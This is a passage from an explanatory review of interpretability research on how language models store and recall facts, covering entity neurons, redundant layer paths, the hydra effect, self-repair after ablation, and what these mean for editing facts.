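The researchers recorded activations at the end of each name. In all three pairs with a shared neuron, both names end with the same word, while the pairs that share only their first word have different neurons. This suggests that some of these neurons respond mainly to the last word.

The clearest case is Helen of Troy, for whom the search probably chose the Troy neuron because her name ends in "Troy". Suppressing that neuron didn't reduce the model's recall of facts about her enough for the neuron to pass the test. A neuron for Helen would have to respond to the combination of "Helen" and "Troy", like the neurons for whole names that Google DeepMind considered in its study of athletes.

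The Madrid neuron is more of a problem for selectivity, because suppressing it impaired recall for both a city and a football club. The club is in Madrid, so the model may need to represent the city to answer questions about the club, in which case the overlap reflects a real connection between them. The Japanese pair is not a serious objection, because both names refer to Japan, though at different times. Mexico and New Mexico show that the model can use different neurons for names that end in the same word.

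### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on seven models: the original and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the newer Qwen3-8B, and four from other developers. In the instruction-tuned version, 123 neurons passed the suppression test, close to the 131 in the original. These two results are not fully independent, because instruction tuning starts from the original model's weights and may change its early layers very little.

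Qwen3-8B is a better test of whether the result generalises within the family. The search again found neurons mainly in the early layers, but only 42 entities both passed the suppression test and had a question the model could answer, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5. Activating Obama's top neuron in Qwen3, neuron 2883 in layer 0, had little effect. The comparison between Obama and Trump was also noisier, so the researchers used London and Paris instead, which gave a clearer result. Switching examples is fine for illustration, but it makes the new example weak evidence of how often the method works.

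For the four models from other families, the researchers counted an injection as successful if it brought the answer's probability back to at least 30 per cent of its value with the real name and beat both controls by a set margin. They activated up to five neurons and again chose the best strength for each entity.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Injection succeeded | Successes as a share of all 200 |
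|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 of 131 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 2.5% |

Injection succeeded slightly more often in OLMo than in Qwen, but the first test had already excluded over four-fifths of OLMo's entities. In the Obama and Trump comparison on OLMo, suppressing the target's neuron also reduced recall for the control, so the neuron was less selective. When the researchers changed the spelling, language or form of a name, these four models kept the same top neuron in only 30 to 50 per cent of cases.

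The results from Llama and Mistral make it hard to treat entity cells as a general feature of language models. These models may still have such neurons, but a score based on two prompts may rank the wrong ones first. They may also represent each entity with a group of neurons that each have little effect alone. The researchers suggest that the mixture of training data could explain why the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5, and they also mention differences in architecture. Training seems the more likely explanation, because Qwen, Llama and Mistral models have very similar designs.

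Even in Qwen2.5, most entities probably don't have their own neuron, since layers 0 to 5 contain about 114,000 MLP neurons and English Wikipedia has articles on several million subjects. The researchers chose 200 of the most popular entities and caution that their clearest results are for popular entities.

### Why a neuron for Obama is not a neuron for a fact

The search was unlikely to find a neuron for a single fact, because the stability score selects neurons that respond to Obama regardless of the attribute in the prompt. A neuron that responded only to the combination of Obama and "spouse" would be active on some prompts about Obama and inactive on others, so its stability score would be low.

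A neuron of this kind adds a multiple of the same writing vector for every question about Obama, so it can't determine whether the answer should be "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Other parts of the model have to combine its contribution with the relation in the question, which fits the three-stage account of Geva and colleagues. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) describes a similar division. For simple relations, a linear function applied in the middle layers can often approximate the step from the subject's vector to the object's, so the model seems to use the relation after it has identified the entity.

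Yona and colleagues therefore write that entity cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". Neuron E in the toy network shows how a neuron can give access to facts without storing any. Setting it to zero impairs the answer about Ireland but doesn't affect the one about France, and activating it when the prompt names no country brings back "Dublin". E therefore has influence, selectivity and sufficiency, but the information about Dublin is in neuron A, not in E. E works like the preset button in the radio example from the first section.

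However, the experiments don't prove that the Obama neuron only triggers the recall of facts stored elsewhere. Its writing vector has 3,584 entries, which would be enough for about 70 facts of 100 bits each at the capacity of 2 bits per weight that *Physics of Language Models* reported. The vector could contain codes for Obama's wife, birthplace and party, and later layers would only have to read them, as in the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues built.

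Combining the injection experiment with Meng and colleagues' method of freezing MLPs could help separate these possibilities. An experimenter would activate the Obama neuron at X while fixing the outputs of the MLPs in later layers to their values for an average entity. If the model still answered correctly, the information would have to come from the neuron's writing vector or from attention. Otherwise, the later MLPs would be supplying at least part of it.

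The difference between an entity and a fact also matters for editing. Suppressing Obama's neuron affects what the model recalls about his birthplace and party as well as his marriage, so it can't correct one fact and leave the rest. When Yona and colleagues tried to change only his spouse's name, they used optimisation to find a whole vector to add at the end of his name, instead of adjusting the neuron. The vector had to make the new answer likely while preserving six other facts, such as his birth in Hawaii and the name of his vice president. They present this as an exploratory example with one person.

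The experiments leave out the most important tests of whether setting the neuron to zero deletes information. Nearly all the prompts contain Obama's name or a variant of it, and the neuron responds at the position of that name. The model might retrieve the same facts when asked about the husband of Michelle Obama, or about the 44th president of the United States, without activating the neuron in the usual way. If it could still answer such questions with neuron 10941 set to zero, the facts about Obama would still be in the model.

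## Several layer routes to the same fact

A model can still recall a fact after losing a neuron if it has another way of computing that fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such alternatives among whole layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). They found that recalling a fact usually takes several layers, and that a different set of layers can usually produce the same answer. This is the strongest recent evidence that models spread their facts out. However, some of the layers a model needs to compute an answer may not store any part of the fact.

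### Finding a path for Angela Merkel

The researchers start with a prompt the model gets right, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which it completes with "German". They study how the vectors at the position of her name change from layer to layer. A minimal computation path is a set of layers that changes these vectors enough for the model to answer "German", but fails to if any one layer is removed. A fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths.

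The researchers first find where the path ends. They copy the vectors for Merkel's name after some layer unchanged into every higher layer, while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. If they freeze the vectors too early, the model continues with something like "The". The path ends at the earliest layer where the frozen vectors still lead to "German", which is layer 9 in the worked example.

The researchers next test which of the layers up to 9 the model can do without. They run the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, which the model completes with "English". They feed Gates's vectors to the layers they want to skip and pass Merkel's vectors directly to the next layer on the path. Attention in the skipped layers can still send information to later words, but that information is now about Gates. If the model still outputs "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's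 name.

The researchers always look for the longest jump that works. Jumping from the initial vectors for Merkel's name to layer 5 gives the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 is the first layer on the path. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches layer 9, or until freezing the vectors at the latest layer on the path already gives the right answer. To look for a second path, they repeat the search without requiring it to end by layer 9.

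### Paths for 2,000 facts

Hochman and colleagues did this for 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model got right.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
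| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The lengths count the initial vectors for the name as a step, so the average first path has about 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. Llama's first paths end at layer 4.61 on average, and because the researchers number layers from 0, these paths could include at most 5.6 layers on average. They therefore include nearly all the layers available, and two-thirds of them skip none. The evidence that paths skip layers is much stronger for Qwen, and for the second paths in both models.

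The researchers also built hybrids from the first steps of one path and the last steps of the other. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4 per cent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 per cent in Qwen. So some facts have more than two paths, and there could be others that the search missed because it did not cover every combination of layers.

Feeding in another person's data could itself have changed the paths, so the researchers repeated the search with Merkel's own frozen vectors in the skipped layers. The path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, so their depth depends partly on the method.

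### Whether the final vector contains the answer

If the layers on a path load the answer into the vectors for the name, the vectors at the end of the path should be enough to produce it. The researchers tested this by supplying those vectors in different places. The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer, with results for the first path followed by those for the second.

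| What the model received at the name | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The normal path, then another person's vectors above it | 99.5% / 95.0% | 99.4% / 94.4% |
| Another person's vectors up to the end of the path, then the final vectors | 44.5% / 76.6% | 56.1% / 76.9% |
| The final vectors at the path's layers and above, another person's at the skipped layers | 34.5% / 48.3% | 53.2% / 64.6% |
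| The final vectors at every layer | 37.0% / 62.0% | 62.7% / 78.7% |

The first row shows that the final vectors are necessary. The second row shows that they often aren't sufficient, since on their own they fail for about half of the first paths and three-quarters of the second paths. This is consistent with the freezing test, which left Merkel's earlier vectors in place, so attention could already have passed information from them to later words.

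Interference from the other person's data might explain some of the failures, but not those in the last row, where the model received no such data. That test has a different problem, because it gives the lowest layers vectors that normally occur only in higher layers.

Another experiment supports the idea that the earlier vectors matter. The researchers checked whether each layer on a path only transforms the name's vectors or also has to send information about the subject to later words. At least one layer had to send information in 50.1 per cent of Llama's first paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's. In about 15 per cent of all paths, even layer 0 had to, which surprised the researchers because the model shouldn't have retrieved the fact by then. The model may send the name to later words early and do part of the lookup at their positions. A name like "Merkel" may also make "German" more likely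 without any lookup.

These results don't fully fit the three-stage account, in which extraction comes after enrichment. In many cases, the model seems to use the subject's vector while still building it.

### The hydra effect

Hochman and colleagues relate their second paths to an earlier finding, the hydra effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after ablating one attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer often did more to promote the answer.

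"The Hydra Effect" studied a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights, on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one layer's output at the end of the prompt with that layer's output from other prompts, then measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's answer. When the replaced layer no longer promoted the answer, a later attention layer raised the answer's score more, and late MLPs that normally lower the score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score.

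An ablation therefore measures what the model loses after later components have adjusted, which can be much less than the ablated component normally contributes. This is why neuron A in the toy network looked irrelevant once it had neuron D as a backup. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to how most such experiments define a cause: one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When two events both occur and either alone would produce the effect, neither counts as a cause under this definition.

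*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the other name. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

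The backups are also hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and look for effects that are larger the second time. This comparison would reveal neuron D, which matters only once A is gone. In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

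But a model can also compensate for an ablated component without a backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe a component that adds x to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They found neurons that work this way when they ablated single attention heads in several models. The model's final rescaling step also magnifies what remains after ablation. They estimate that this can offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, though the amount varies greatly from word to word.

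Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposing components explain self-repair generally. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for about half of the preference for the right verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations towards the values for the opposite verdict. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components they tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these opposed the neurons from the start. If the components had switched on only after a loss, their contributions should have stayed flat at first and then risen. The evidence comes mainly from one task, so it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

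A backup component must be able to help produce the answer, so finding one is evidence of redundancy, whereas a component that only pushes against the answer need not contain the fact. With either kind of compensation, a small loss after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablated unit was unimportant. When Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's neurons, BERT kept 71 per cent of the answer's probability, and some of that may have been due to compensation. How much is uncertain, because most of the studies of compensation ablated attention heads or whole layers, in models that, unlike BERT, read from left to right.

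### Whether a second path is a second copy

The researchers create the second paths by sending the name's vectors around some layers and into others, which never happens in ordinary use. The hydra effect, by contrast, appears on its own after an ablation. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these deeper layers to process the subject in a normal run, and that the second paths may be "degenerate remnants of the training process".

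Their own freezing test suggests that the deeper layers aren't necessary. In Llama, the test stops all processing of the name after layer 4.61 on average, and the answer stays the same. To see whether the deeper layers still contribute, an experimenter could disrupt only the layers in the second path and measure the probability of "German", rather than just check whether it is still the top answer.

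Several paths can also exist without several copies of the fact. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the score for "German", while the score for "English" stays at 3.5. The model answers "German" whenever at least four layers run. Freezing the vectors works from layer 4 onwards, so the first path is layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without that limit, the search skips as far ahead as it can and finds layers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A hybrid of layers 1, 2, 5 and 6 also works, and there are 15 minimal paths in all. Yet no layer in this model is a backup. The fact is distributed over all six layers, which together raise the score for "German" a little higher than necessary.

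This example reproduces much of what Hochman and colleagues found, including second paths that end later and hybrids that work. If the later layers each added less than the earlier ones, the second path would also be longer. Evidence for separate copies would be stronger if two paths had no layers in common, but the researchers count any second path that isn't identical to the first. (The redundant neuron sets that Chen and colleagues reported raise a similar problem.)

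### Needing a layer without storing the fact there

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading", and that models store knowledge across several layers. Their experiments support the criticism of the common view better than the claim about storage across layers. The researchers list three things a layer on a path might do: extract part of the answer from its weights, prepare the name's vectors so that another layer can extract it, or convert an extracted answer into a form the rest of the model can use. Only the first is storage, and the search for paths can't distinguish between the three.

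In the toy network, for example, the layers with neurons E and A would both be on the path, but only A's layer contains anything about Dublin.

In real models, some layers in the path probably identify the subject. Llama has to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" before it can look up her language, and in Pythia this kind of combination relied on attention in the two lowest layers. An average path has only five layers, so identifying the subject could take up a large part of it. If we compared the paths for several facts about Merkel, the layers that appear in all of them would probably be the ones that identify her, and a layer that appears for only one fact would be a better candidate for storing that fact.

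The researchers looked for signs that the model had identified the subject. They copied the vector at the end of the name into another prompt, designed to make the model name the person the vector represented. The full name appeared at some point along only 12.9 per cent of Llama's first paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's. This gives little support to the idea that recall normally passes through a clear representation of one entity, as entity cells might suggest. But the model may represent a person in a form that this test can't turn back into a name.

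A layer may also be necessary because it corrects the one before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, whereas independent outputs would average near zero. If one layer adds both useful and misleading information about Merkel, the next may be necessary only because it removes the misleading part.

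This also casts some doubt on whether the paths are minimal. Hochman and colleagues reason that taking the longest possible jump at each step leaves no superfluous layers. But when they reject a jump, all the layers after it are still running, and the jump might have worked if the search had already removed a later layer that was spoiling the answer.

The method is also too coarse to show whether a fact depends on a few neurons or many. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so an average first path includes about 70,000, as well as the attention in those layers. A fact might depend on thousands of these neurons or on only one in each layer. A fact with one essential neuron in each of four layers would be distributed by Hochman and colleagues' standard, but would also match Dai and colleagues' count of about four neurons per fact. The results do count against the idea that one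 layer can recall a fact alone.

### Why edits can work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will work, and Hochman and colleagues also offer an explanation for this. If the model must transform the subject's vectors several times to reach an answer, an edit can succeed by changing any one of those steps, even if the model doesn't store the fact there.

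This explanation is plausible for edits to early layers, but the researchers didn't edit any facts to test it. It accounts less well for edits to later layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME worked nearly as well at layers 17, 21 and 25 as at layer 6. If paths in GPT-J end about as early as they do in Llama and Qwen, those later layers aren't necessary steps for most facts. Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute fits these cases better.

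If edits work by changing a necessary step, editing a layer on a fact's path should work better than editing a layer the path skips. If they work by overriding the old answer, whether the layer is on the path should make little difference. An experimenter could test the two explanations by editing both kinds of layer in Qwen3, where most paths skip some layers, and scoring the edits on reworded questions, where success varies more.
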